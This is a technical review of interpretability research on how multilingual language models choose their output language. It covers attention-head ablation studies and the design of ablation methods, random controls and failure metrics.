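In a harder version of the task, the model had to name a small drawing of one of 16 objects inside a circle. A new search for output-language heads found 10 of the 16 heads identified earlier, including the two strongest. Setting the heads to their English averages again produced English every time, but zero ablation produced English in only 23.7 per cent of runs. If no Chinese answers switched to English here either, the rate for German and French together was about 36 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for the coloured shapes.

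The heads can therefore make the model output English on both tasks, but removing them produces English far less reliably. Object names are often several tokens long, which made nearly every intervention less effective on this task.

The English averages also worked on ordinary photographs. The researchers asked in German which animals, vehicles or other objects a photograph contained, and excluded answers that began with a word spelled the same in German and English, such as "Giraffe". Setting the 16 heads to their English averages turned 96.5 per cent of the remaining answers into English. Doing the same to 16 random heads left 97 per cent of those answers in German.

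In the 4B model from the same family, which has about half as many parameters, zero ablation turned 54 per cent of the German and French answers into English and again none of the Chinese ones. In the 2B model, it turned 76 per cent of the German and French answers into English, and only 7 per cent of the Chinese answers stayed in Chinese. The smallest model thus lacks an adequate second route for Chinese. Its 16 heads are also less specialised. Copying their outputs from another run changed the language alone in 23.7 per cent of cases and reproduced the other run's word in 55.7 per cent.

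### German and French in the GAPERON models

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used ordinary text instead of questions to look for the heads that set the output language in GAPERON, a family of English–French models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They split each of 1,000 English passages into an opening and a continuation, and had another model translate both parts into French, German, Italian and Spanish.

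For example, in one condition, both the opening and the continuation were in German. In the other, the opening was in English and the continuation in German, so nothing in the opening indicated that German would follow. The researchers replaced one head's output in the second condition with its average output in the first and measured how much more probable the first German token became. A head scores high if it passes on the information that the text is in German.

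At most ten heads stood out in each model, and they were largely the same for all four languages. In the 8B model, the top-ten lists for any two languages shared five to eight heads (a Jaccard index of 0.33 to 0.67, compared with less than 0.01 by chance). The evidence covers only European languages written in the Latin alphabet, so it does not show whether the model would use the same heads for Arabic or Chinese.

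In all three model sizes, French shared fewer heads with the other languages than they shared with one another. The researchers suggest that some heads came to specialise in French because the training data contained so much of it.

They then disabled some of these heads and compared the perplexity of the continuation with its value after disabling random heads. For German, perplexity rose more than in the random control in every model, by about 0.2 to 50. For French, the difference was noticeable in the 1B model but almost zero in the two larger ones.

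The study disabled only five heads for French and six for German in the 8B model. It is mainly about secret phrases that make GAPERON change language, and the ablation included only output-language heads that also respond to such a phrase. Other output-language heads stayed on, and they may matter more for French.

The researchers attribute the difference between German and French to the training data, but describe its effect in two ways. They call French a "default mode" for these models, and also propose that the models have redundant pathways for French that compensate for the missing heads. If French is a default, a model that loses its German signal should sometimes drift into French. If French has backup pathways, a search like the one for Chinese in Qwen3-VL-8B should find them, and disabling them along with the original heads should raise perplexity. The ablation does not show which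 explanation is right, because it measured how well the models predicted a given text, not which language they would write.

Chinese in Qwen3-VL-8B fits the same pattern if the model was trained on much more Chinese than German or French, which is likely because a Chinese company developed it. But two model families are too few to establish the link, and the languages and tests also differed between them.

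### When the model settles on a language

The 16 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B act in layers 19 to 35, although the last token carries some language information by layer 4. In another experiment, Gandikota and colleagues added the vector for a new English noun to the residual stream during German, French and Chinese runs. When they added it at layer 26, the model wrote the noun in the language of the question in 74.6 per cent of cases and in English in 4.6 per cent. When they added it after the output-language heads had acted, the model wrote the noun in English in 69.2 per cent of cases and translated it in 3.8 per cent. The choice of language therefore takes effect late, after the model has selected what to name.

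Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, found a similar order in three other models, using only text. They paired translation tasks with the same content, one the model did well, such as Hindi to English, and one it did badly, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They then copied the residual stream vector at the last token of the prompt from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time.

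In Gemma-3-4B, copying had almost no effect before layer 15. At layer 16, most outputs switched to English, and a vector from an unrelated sentence caused the switch just as well as one from the matching sentence, so the vector carried a general signal for English. From layer 17, the vector also carried content, and the matching sentence began to give better translations. Switches to a specific language other than English first appeared in later layers.

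| Model | Layers | Switch to English | Content | Specific other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The last column is the least certain. It comes from two pairs of closely related languages, and in Gemma copying switched at most 12 per cent of outputs from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish and 8 per cent from Ukrainian to Russian. For more distant pairs, such as Khmer to Chinese, copying switched up to 44 per cent of outputs. Those switches mostly began at layers 22 to 24, which supports the late figure for Gemma.

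The rates may be low because the prompt still names the original target language just before the last token, so heads in later layers could read the name again and undo the change. Qian and Scherrer caution that their method shows what information the last token holds at each layer, and that the model may compute or store the language elsewhere.

The early preference for English does not appear in every model. Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026), in *LinguaMap*, converted the vector after each layer into words and identified their language. When Qwen-3-32B received prompts entirely in another language, English words dominated until layer 55 of 64, when words in the prompt's language overtook them. In Bloom-7.1B, English stayed below 10 per cent at every layer. Arabic, Hindi and Japanese were strong in its early layers, weakened in the middle and recovered after layer 20.

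Tamo and colleagues also trained only the last two layers of Qwen-3-32B on exam questions with English instructions and content in another language. On new questions of this kind, the share of answers in the intended language rose from 8 to 99.6 per cent, nearly as high as after training the whole model. Training the last layers can therefore correct the language, but the error may begin earlier, since everything the model computes passes through the last layers. Training randomly chosen layers raised the share to 98.3 per cent but cut accuracy to 1.7 per cent, compared with 74.4 per cent after training only the last two.

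Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, tested seven models from four families by pushing their internal vectors along the direction that best separates two languages. This could switch every model between English and Chinese, but the most effective layers depended on the model, the language pair and the direction of the switch. In all eight combinations of model and language that included English, pushing a model towards English worked over a wider range of layers and strengths than pushing it away. Between Chinese and Spanish, neither direction had a consistent advantage.

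Srivastav also tried to remove the language information by ablating this direction in Qwen 3.5-2B while it was writing Chinese. Ablating it in the early and middle layers changed little. At the last layer, the share of Chinese characters fell from 89 to 18 per cent, and the output became mostly English. The method sets the vector's position along the direction to the average over English and Chinese sentences, so it does not remove the information completely. This average is halfway between the two languages, and from there the model usually wrote English.

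## Whether shared components do the same work in every language

Researchers know what output-language heads do because they identified these heads by changing the language and observing the model's answer. Liu and colleagues, however, identified language-general heads by importance alone, so what these heads do is still unknown. A head could rank high in every language because it tracks the subject of a sentence, repeats names from earlier in the text, or is needed for any input, including computer code.

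### A test that would separate the explanations

The shared heads may handle grammar or meaning that languages have in common, copy earlier text, or serve a more general function, such as giving attention a default target. An induction head copies by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and raising the probability of whatever followed it. If "waxwing" consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", then the next time "w" appears, the head attends to the earlier "ax" and makes "ax" more likely. This works in any script, even for meaningless strings. Wikipedia articles repeat names and technical terms, so induction heads should score high on them in every language.

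An experimenter could separate these explanations by disabling the shared heads together, then disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers, and comparing the damage on different kinds of material.

| Material | If the heads handle grammar or meaning | If they copy | If they do upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentences in many languages | Large loss | Loss mainly at repeated words | Large loss |
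| A string of random tokens, repeated | Little loss | Large loss in the second copy | Large loss |
| Sums such as 47 + 38 | Little loss | Little loss | Large loss |
| Computer code | Some loss | Loss mainly at repeated names | Large loss |

Code is the least clear case because it has its own grammar. The heads may also do a mixture of jobs, so it would help to test them one at a time as well.

No published study appears to have run this test on language-general heads. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* tested its translation heads on other tasks, but those also used ordinary language. The test could follow the design of *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), which looked for neurons, single units in the feed-forward networks, that matter for arithmetic written as symbols, as word problems and as code. Disabling the neurons common to all three formats quickly ruined performance,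 while disabling random neurons had little effect. Keeping only the common neurons in the late feed-forward networks preserved nearly all of the performance. An experimenter could replace the three formats with languages and the neurons with heads, and add a task that involves no language.

### Copying tokens and copying words

Copying and meaning partly overlap as explanations. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguished heads that copy one token at a time from heads that copy a whole word. To find the second kind, they measured whether a head's output made the token after next more likely. A head that promotes "wing" before the model has written "ax" is probably copying the whole word "waxwing".

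They then used mean ablation to disable the top heads of either kind, gave models a list of ten words, and had them produce a matching list. In Llama-2-7B, disabling the word-copying heads made the model less accurate at translating into English and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but did not affect exact copying. Disabling the token-copying heads made the model fail to copy nonsense, but it could still translate. The model could still copy English words after either intervention, because either kind of head can do it. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly, but the results for token-copying heads in Pythia-6.9B were less clear.

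Both token-copying and word-copying heads could be language-general, since token-copying heads would need no knowledge of any language and word-copying heads seem to carry meaning. With 32 token-copying heads disabled, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence that it should have repeated, and Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop in a different form. Both outputs were still coherent. Liu and colleagues saw repetition and nonsense when they disabled the LAHIS heads, so the loss of token copying probably does not fully explain their result, although they used different models.

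### Attention to the first token

When no token is relevant to a head, the head still has to attend to something, often an attention sink such as the first token. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head outputs almost nothing. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) describes such a head as dormant.

Disabling a dormant head should do no harm, but the evidence is mixed. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) disabled single heads in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, and found that disabling those with the most attention on the first token, known as sinks, had very little effect on performance on exam questions. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that many of the heads that had the largest effects when disabled were sinks, especially early in training. One of the universal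 heads that Bair and colleagues found may also be a sink.

These findings are compatible if most such heads are idle and a few are essential. Depth may distinguish the two kinds. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* links high sink scores to dispensable heads in the deeper layers, whereas Bair and colleagues' universal heads are usually in the first two. Heads with high LAHIS scores are also mostly in the lower layers, so upkeep remains a plausible explanation for some of the shared heads. Attention patterns alone would not settle the question, because an idle head and an essential one can have the same pattern.

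### The same task in English and Chinese

*The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), the study closest to the separating test, compared a change of language with a change of task. It gave BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, if Susan and Mary are in a bar and Susan hands someone a drink, the missing last word is "Mary". The study counted how often each head made a sizeable contribution across 50 sentences in English and 50 in Chinese. The correlation between these counts was 0.72 for the two languages, and 0.48 for the English sentences and an unrelated English task about verb tense.

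Changing the language therefore changed the set of active heads less than changing the task did. Upkeep alone would not explain this difference, since upkeep heads should be active in both tasks. But a correlation of 0.48 between unrelated tasks is substantial, and many of the heads active in both tasks were also active in Chinese. The researchers suggest that these heads are "generically important", although they did not test this. Without the control, the correlation of 0.72 would have exaggerated how much of the sharing was specific to the task.

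Earlier work on GPT-2 found heads that detect a repeated name, heads that reduce attention to it, and heads that copy the other name. In BLOOM-560M, nearly the same heads had these roles in English and Chinese. This is much better evidence of shared work than a ranking of heads, though part of the work is copying. Separately trained English-only and Chinese-only models also developed heads with similar roles, so models can arrive at the same solution without being trained on both languages.

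Researchers tested Qwen2-0.5B on sentences that repeat a verb in another tense, which changes "walk" to "walked" in English but leaves the Chinese verb unchanged. One attention head copied the verb in both languages. Another promoted past-tense forms and was often active only in English, so the sharing stopped where the grammars differ. The Chinese evidence is weaker because the model ranked the correct verb first in only 26 per cent of Chinese cases, compared with 58 per cent of English ones.

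### Subject–verb agreement in 29 languages

In August 2026, Gidi and colleagues studied a single grammatical operation in far more languages. Their prompts gave a verb and a pronoun, and the model had to finish the verb. For example, the Spanish verb "meter" ("to put") becomes "meto" after "yo" ("I") and "metes" after "tú" ("you"). They kept only verbs whose two forms differ in the last token, here "o" or "es", and only prompts that the model completed correctly.

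They then copied one head's output from the "tú" prompt into the "yo" prompt. With $\Delta$ for the score of "es" minus the score of "o", the head's effect is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{yo}}}{\Delta_{\text{tú}} - \Delta_{\text{yo}}}$$

If $\Delta$ is 4 in the "tú" prompt and −3 in the "yo" prompt, and copying the head's output from the first into the second raises $\Delta$ there to −1.6, the recovery is 1.4/7, or 0.2. A head that outputs the same vector in both prompts scores zero, so a constant output cannot explain a high score. The head is also unlikely to be copying the ending from the prompt, because the correct ending does not appear there.

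Among the 24 languages whose verbs change with the subject, the correlation between two languages' head scores averaged 0.59 across six models but varied widely (standard deviation 0.32). On a broader measure, Danish, Norwegian, Swedish and Chinese, whose verbs don't change, were less similar to the 24. English verbs change only after "he", "she" or "it", and in all six models the English scores were closer to those of the 24 languages with these subjects than with others. The heads therefore seem to respond to the grammatical operation, not just to the language or the form of the prompt.

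Gidi and colleagues then compared how heads in the top 20 for both languages of a pair divided their attention among the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else just before the model wrote the ending. The average similarity between languages was about 0.93.

The similarity of 0.93 is weaker evidence than it seems. Top heads in the 24 languages gave on average 0.29 of their attention to the pronoun, 0.02 to the infinitive and 0.69 to everything else. In the languages without verb endings, the averages were 0.18, 0.06 and 0.76. These two profiles have a cosine similarity of 0.98, even though the first group gives the pronoun about 60% more attention. If the researchers used cosine similarity, most heads would look alike because most of their attention goes to everything else. Comparing different heads in the same two languages would show how far 0.93 is above the usual similarity between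 heads.

The rankings also ignore the sign of the effect, so a head that promotes the right ending in Spanish and suppresses it in Finnish would count as shared, and it could attend to the pronoun in both languages. A head's attention can also be a misleading guide to how much the model depends on it. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, some heads attended strongly to a relevant word, but reducing that attention to almost zero did not significantly affect accuracy, probably because other heads performed the same function.

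A more direct test would copy a head's output from a Spanish prompt with "tú" into a German prompt with "ich" ("I") and check whether the German verb takes the ending for "you". If it does, that would show that the head's signal means the same in both languages, as Lasnier and colleagues showed for translation signals. Gidi and colleagues also studied Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models Liu and colleagues scored, so comparing the two lists of heads would show whether any language-general heads handle agreement.

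### The same heads, the wrong country

A head can have the same role in two languages but perform it well in only one. *Bridging the Language Gap* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) studied questions that require two facts, such as what the capital is of the country where the actor Anna Faris is a citizen. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered "Washington" in English but answered "Toronto" in Italian.

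The researchers used attribution patching to trace which heads and neurons led to each answer. Seventy per cent of the ten most important heads were the same in English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. In the Anna Faris example, one shared head drew on neurons for the United States in English and on neurons for Canada in Italian. Strengthening the neurons for the United States and suppressing those for Canada changed the Italian answer to "Washington". The model evidently had the fact but did not retrieve it in Italian.

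Disabling the top 40 heads reduced accuracy from 87 per cent to nearly zero, while disabling random heads had almost no effect. Disabling random heads had a much larger effect when *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* tested the same model on mathematics, where it had to write out a long solution.

Sun and colleagues then trained only the important heads on 2,000 Japanese questions that the model had answered correctly in English but not in Japanese. The table shows percentage accuracy on new questions. The other seven languages are English, Chinese, Arabic, Polish, Hebrew, Vietnamese and Italian.

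| What was trained | Japanese | Average of the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 | 16.1 |
| The whole model | 22.4 | 14.2 |
| The 100 lowest-ranked heads | 17.1 | 17.7 |
| The 40 highest-ranked heads | 20.3 | 18.4 |

Training the top 40 heads on Japanese improved performance in all seven other languages, which suggests that the heads have related functions across these languages. It also lowered scores on general tests by an average of only 0.85 points, compared with 24.58 after training the whole model.

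The control weakens the case for these particular heads, because training the 100 lowest-ranked heads produced about two thirds as much gain in the other seven languages. Much of the improvement may therefore come from practice with this kind of question, combined with a method that changes few weights. Training the top 40 heads worked better in every language, but the advantage outside Japanese averaged only 0.7 points. Even English accuracy reached only 27.4 per cent, so either misrouting is not the only problem or the training did not fully correct it.

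### Removing individual weights

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for shared components smaller than a head. In *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models*, they trained LLaMA-2 further in six languages and selected the weights that changed least relative to their size. Disrupting 3 per cent of the weights ruined the model's predictions in all 30 languages tested.

A year later, largely the same team used a different selection method in *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). They scored each weight by multiplying it by its gradient, taking the absolute value and adding up the results over the six languages. They then set the top 3 per cent of weights in each matrix to zero. Perplexity rose above 40,000 in all 11 languages in the main results. In the 7B model, it rose from 8.7 to 295,356 in Chinese and from 5.8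 to 40,127 in Vietnamese. Removing random weights from this model raised perplexity by only 11 to 17 per cent.

LLaMA-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so a model that gave them all equal probability would have a perplexity of 32,000. The damaged model's perplexity was even higher. A breakdown this complete would probably affect code and arithmetic too, and it does not indicate that the missing weights deal with language in particular.

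An experiment that removed 1 per cent of a model's weights and then retrained it also fits the upkeep explanation. Training on only 2,000 Chinese samples reduced perplexity on English text from 4.2 million to 14.4, close to normal. Chinese text could hardly have taught the model English, so its knowledge of English must have survived in the remaining weights. When the researchers kept the removed weights at zero during training, the model recovered its Chinese but not its English, even after 200,000 samples. They conclude that the removed region contains multilingual competence, but it could equally contain something the model needs to use any of its knowledge.

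A few weights have a disproportionate effect on the model. Resetting a single weight in the first layers of the 13B model raised perplexity on Chinese from 5.9 to 83,224. That weight belongs to an outlier dimension, a position in the residual stream vector where values are unusually large. Removing enough important weights outside the outlier dimensions also caused a collapse.

The random control is also weaker than it looks, because both selection methods favour large weights. If a weight of 1 and a weight of 0.01 each change by 0.005, this counts under the earlier method as a change of 0.5 per cent for the larger and 50 per cent for the smaller. The later method's score multiplies by the weight. Random weights are mostly smaller, so removing them disrupts the model less. Removing random weights of matching size would be a fairer comparison.

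The same method did find more selective regions. Removing weights important only for Russian sharply raised perplexity in Russian and Ukrainian but had little effect on other languages. The Arabic region mattered for both Arabic and Persian, which are unrelated but share a script. Some of these weights may therefore process letters or tokens instead of grammar.

### How much of the shared region is attention

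About a third of the region lies in attention weights because Zhang, Zhao and colleagues selected the same percentage of weights from every matrix, and attention matrices hold about a third of the weights in LLaMA-2's layers. The region's attention weights were concentrated in certain heads, which differed from layer to layer.

Removing only some kinds of weight is more informative. The table shows the 7B model's perplexity after the researchers removed the ten most important rows or columns from each matrix of one kind. Removing ten random rows or columns from the attention matrices left perplexity at about 6.5.

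| Weights removed | All ten | Sparing the two outlier dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, parts of individual heads | 875 | 861 |
| Attention, connections to residual stream positions | 68,170 | 431,318 |
| Feed-forward networks | 239,016 | 16.9 |

Most of the damage from cutting parts of the feed-forward networks came from the outlier dimensions. This was not true of attention, so attention weights are essential in their own right. But these cuts remove small parts of many heads, so they don't show that any particular head is essential.

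In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (April 2026), Cui, Sun and colleagues applied a similar method to six models from the LLaMA2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. They trained each model further on novels in English, Chinese and French, and removed the 1 per cent of weights most important for the three languages combined. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity on English text rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million.

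Cui and colleagues also used the models' internal vectors to predict brain activity in 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in their native language. Removing the shared weights reduced the accuracy of these predictions by 60 per cent. Removing weights important mainly for one language reduced accuracy less, and mostly for native speakers of that language. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the larger drop may partly reflect a general breakdown of the model, despite a control with random weights. They suggest comparing removals that do equal damage to the model's language ability.

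The researchers removed 1 per cent of the weights from each kind of matrix in each layer, including keys, values and two kinds of feed-forward matrix, so their method again fixed attention's share of this region. If those four were the only kinds affected, attention would make up about 27 per cent of the region in LLaMA2-7B, but less than 3 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B, where groups of heads share their keys and values. In the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the removed attention weights clustered in some of the heads. The researchers did not disable those heads alone, and they left comparing heads with feed-forward networks to future work.

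## How the choice of ablation, control and metric changes the result

Experiments that disable heads differ in almost every part of their design, so a larger drop in one study does not mean that the heads it disabled matter more. The table compares six of these experiments.

| Study | How it chose heads | Heads disabled | Ablation | Random heads | Languages | Metric | Output language measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
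| Liu and colleagues, shared heads | LAHIS score, high in every language | About 10 of 1,024 or 34 of 672 | Zero | Same number; layers and draws not stated | 7 per model | BERTScore | No |
| *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* | Attention to the needle, ranked for each language | 15, 25 or 50 of 784 or 1,024 | Very low attention scores | Same number; layers and draws not stated | 5 | Accuracy, word overlap | Only within an "other" category |
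| Lasnier and colleagues | Activation patching | 1 per cent or more | Zero | New set for each text | 11 | BLEU, MetricX | Yes |
| *The Interlingua Hypothesis* | Attribution patching | 10 of 1,024 | Mean | Same layers | 8 | BLEU, probability margins | No |
| Gandikota and colleagues | Activation patching | 16 or more of 1,152 | Zero, or one language's average | Same layers | 4 | Match with accepted words | Yes |
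| Kim, Choe and colleagues | LAHIS score, then single ablations | 70 or 42 of 5,120 | Mean | 20 sets, same layers | 5 | Loss on the right answer | No |

### What takes the place of a disabled head

Replacing a head's output can harm a model in two ways, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes the information the head carried about the text. Spoofing is the harm done by the substitute itself, which may make later layers respond as if the text were a different one, or may give them a combination of values that never occurred in training. Only the harm from deletion measures how much the model needs the head's information.

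A hypothetical head signals which language to write in. Its output $z$ is 11 when the user wants German and 9 when the user wants English, and later layers give German a score of $4(z - 10)$ relative to English. One user in ten wants German.

| Output used | $z$ | Probability of German | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact head | 11 or 9 | 98% or 2% | 0.02 |
| Zero | 0 | Almost 0 | 4.00 |
| Mean | 9.2 | 4% | 0.36 |
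| Optimal constant | 9.45 | 10% | 0.33 |

All three substitutes remove the same information, because none of them depends on what the user wants. But zero is far outside the head's normal range. It gives a score of −40, ten times as strong as the score from a real request for English, which makes the loss about 12 times as high as with the best constant. A test that recorded only the more probable language would not show this difference, because English is more probable with all three.

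Li and Janson propose using the best constant, a method they call optimal ablation. They find the constant by starting from the mean and adjusting it step by step to reduce the loss. They measure loss against the intact model's predictions, whereas the example uses the right answers. No other substitute that ignores the text can give a lower average loss. This is true even of a substitute drawn at random, because its expected loss is an average over constants, none of which has a lower loss than the best one.

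They compared the methods in GPT-2 small, on English sentences that name two people, repeat one name and should end with the other. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11.1 per cent as much loss as zero ablation and 33.0 per cent as much as mean ablation. From this they inferred that spoofing accounted for at least 89 per cent of the damage from zero ablation and 67 per cent from mean ablation. These figures come from one small model and one task, and cover feed-forward networks as well as attention heads.

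The ablation method also changes which components look important. Li and Janson built a reference ranking of components by the effect of replacing each component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. The correlation with this ranking was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.907 for optimal ablation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reduced a model to the components needed for one task and found that, with zero ablation, the reduced model had to keep more components to perform well.

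Liu and colleagues and Lasnier and colleagues both used zero ablation, so the losses they measured probably include some spoofing. Their random controls correct for this only if the random heads' average outputs are about as large as those of the selected heads. Zeroing can also understate what a head can do. In one case, zeroing a set of heads switched far fewer answers to English than setting the same heads to their English averages.

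In mean and optimal ablation, the substitute depends on the texts used to compute it, a weakness that matters especially in multilingual work. On German requests alone, the invented head's mean is 11, its normal value for German, so mean ablation would change nothing and the head would look useless. To remove the language signal, an experimenter has to average over several languages, preferably with equal numbers of texts. The mean of the example's 9:1 mixture is still weighted towards English.

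The result also depends on which tokens the ablation covers. Disabling a head throughout a summarisation test affects both how the model reads the article and how it writes the summary. Disabling it only from the first word of the summary would leave the reading unchanged, so comparing the two results would show which stage depends on the head.

### How other components compensate

Ablation can also make an important head look dispensable if backup components replace part of its output, an effect called self-repair. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the score of the right token. If later heads add 1.4 more than usual when it is removed, the score drops by only 0.6. The later heads have then compensated for 70 per cent of the loss, as in the case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite.

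Some compensation happens without any backup head, because transformers rescale the residual stream vector before passing it to each component. Suppose one head contributes a vector of length 6, and everything else adds up to a vector of length 8 at right angles to it. The total length is 10. Without the head it is 8, so rescaling to the same length makes everything else 1.25 times as large as before. If the other components also raise the right token's logit, their contribution to it grows by a quarter.

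Redundancy has a similar effect, but the second source of information exists before the ablation. In their main experiment, Gandikota and colleagues asked a model for the letter inside a particular shape. Just before the answer, 32 heads read that letter from the image. When the researchers hid the image from these heads, the model still gave the right answer 88.2 per cent of the time. The model had also read the letter at earlier tokens of the prompt, and blocking that route too reduced accuracy to 2.6 per cent.

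An experimenter can detect self-repair by disabling a head while holding later components at their outputs from the intact run. If this does more damage than disabling the head alone, those components had been compensating. The test is easiest to interpret for components near the end of the network, because holding a component fixed also blocks any damage that would have passed through it.

Spoofing exaggerates a head's importance and self-repair understates it. Both effects vary in size from head to head, so no fixed correction can turn a loss under zero ablation into a measure of how much the model depends on that head.

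### What a fair random control needs

Random heads should come from the same layers as the selected ones, because damage in an early layer can affect everything after it. Liu and colleagues say only that they disabled the same number of random heads, so readers would have to check the released code to see how they chose those heads. The high-scoring heads in their study are mostly in the lower layers. If all ten shared heads in Aya-23-8B were in the lowest eight of its 32 layers, a random draw from the whole model would put only 2.5 heads there on average. Such a control would not show whether the damage came from losing these ten heads in particular or from losing any ten heads in the lower layers.

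The random heads should also have outputs similar in size to those of the selected heads. For zero ablation, an experimenter can match each selected head with one in the same layer whose output vector has a similar average length. Mean ablation leaves the average output in place, so the heads should instead be matched on how far their outputs typically vary from their averages. If a head matters because its output is large, matching by size can hide part of its effect, so it is best to report results with and without size matching.

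A single random set of heads can be a misleading control. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, disabling ten selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B reduced the model's preference for grammatical German sentences by 0.111, almost six times the 0.019 reduction from disabling random heads in the same layers. A test of German alone would have missed that the order was reversed in English, where the reduction was 0.025 for the selected heads and 0.095 for the random ones.

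With many random sets, an experimenter can calculate how often chance would do as much damage. If $b$ of $m$ random sets are at least as harmful as the selected set, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b + 1}{m + 1}$$

If the selected set were just another random draw, it and the $m$ random sets would all be equally likely to do the most damage. When none of 20 random sets does as much damage as the selected set, $p$ is 1/21, or 0.048, just under the usual 5 per cent threshold. Kim, Choe and colleagues drew 20 random sets. With only five random sets, $p$ cannot be lower than 1/6.

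With only one random set of heads, the lowest possible p-value is 1/2, and testing more languages with the same set doesn't change that. This p-value doesn't depend on the size of the gap, so the large gap Liu and colleagues found is stronger evidence than a p-value of 1/2 suggests. But one set cannot show how much the damage varies between sets. Testing each of their 14 combinations of model and language separately, with an overall false-positive risk of at most 5 per cent, would take 279 random sets per model. Averaging the damage over languages first would leave only one test per model.

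Lasnier and colleagues draw new random heads for each text, so their control mixes variation between sets of heads with variation between texts. To calculate the p-value above, they would need to run each random set on all the texts. Gandikota and colleagues calculate error margins by resampling their test cases, so their margins also don't account for variation due to which random heads were chosen.

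Other parts of Gandikota and colleagues' design are worth copying. For the letter task, they ranked heads on 200 pairs of runs, used another 100 to choose how many heads to include, and measured the effect on 500 more, so that heads could not look important only because they suited the test cases. They also checked whether patching the output-language heads does harm in itself, by copying in those heads' outputs from a run in the same language. The answer stayed the same in every case with coloured shapes, but in only 91.1 per cent of cases with drawn objects.

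### Why single-head scores do not add up

Even exact importance scores for single heads are not enough to predict the effect of disabling them together. The table shows the points of accuracy lost in three invented models, each with two important heads.

| Relationship between heads A and B | A disabled | B disabled | Both disabled | Sum of single losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate jobs | 20 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
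| Each can replace the other | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Consecutive steps of one process | 30 | 30 | 30 | 60 |

The two routes that keep Qwen3-VL-8B answering in Chinese are a real case of the second kind. The letter task has an example of the third kind. Some heads find the panel with the right shape, and others carry its location to the token just before the answer. Stopping the location-carrying heads from reading the text left only 7.8 per cent of answers right, so also disabling the heads that find the panel could lower accuracy by at most 7.8 points.

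Redundancy can also make important heads harder to find. Gandikota and colleagues hid the image from one head at a time and ranked the heads by how much this hurt the answer. Even hiding it from the top 256 heads together made at most 2.5 per cent of answers wrong. Patching worked better because it adds new information, whereas hiding the image removes information that the model also has elsewhere. When they copied the queries of the 32 heads that patching identified, the model read the letter from a different panel in 74 per cent of cases.

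An experimenter could measure these interactions completely for the ten shared heads in Aya-23-8B. Ten heads have only 1,024 combinations of on and off, so testing them all on a small set of texts is feasible and would take as many runs as disabling each of the model's heads in turn. The results would give exact Shapley values for the ten heads with the rest of the model intact, and would show whether one or two heads cause most of the damage. The 34 shared heads in Llama-3.2-3B have about 17 billion combinations, so an experimenter would have to test a sample of them.

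### Measuring each kind of failure

Lasnier and colleagues came closest to separately measuring the failures that a single quality score combines. They used BLEU, a language classifier and MetricX, a language model trained to predict human judgements of translation errors, but they described repetition only through examples.

A language model used as a judge can sort failures by type, but it needs a separate category for each type and the option of choosing more than one. The judge in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* gave each answer a single label, so it could not record that an answer was both repetitive and in the wrong language. In the check against a human annotator, the judge labelled six answers "other", the category that included wrong-language text, and the annotator agreed on only two.

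Four automatic measures would separate most failures. The table shows how each would typically compare with the intact model's output in the same language.

| Output | Lines in the right language | Repeated word sequences | Perplexity under a separate model | Overlap with the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Normal | High | Low | Normal |
| Nonsense | Unreliable | Normal | High | Low |
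| Mixed languages | Some | Normal | Normal or high | Normal |
| Off-target text | None | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| Copied input | All in summaries, none in translations | Normal | Normal | High |

Repetitive text would look fluent if judged by perplexity alone, because the next word is easy to predict once a phrase has repeated a few times. A language classifier assigns a language even to nonsense, so it is best to check for repetition and nonsense before interpreting the label. Thai and Chinese don't put spaces between words, so it is more practical to check for repeated sequences of characters than of words. Names and quotations in other languages can make good text look mixed, so people who read the language should check a sample.

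An experiment should use the same prompts and measures with the model intact, with random heads disabled and with the selected heads disabled. Small samples can miss rare failures. When Liu and colleagues disabled heads important for English in Mistral-7B, all 100 summaries in each language were in the right language, but this result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3 per cent.

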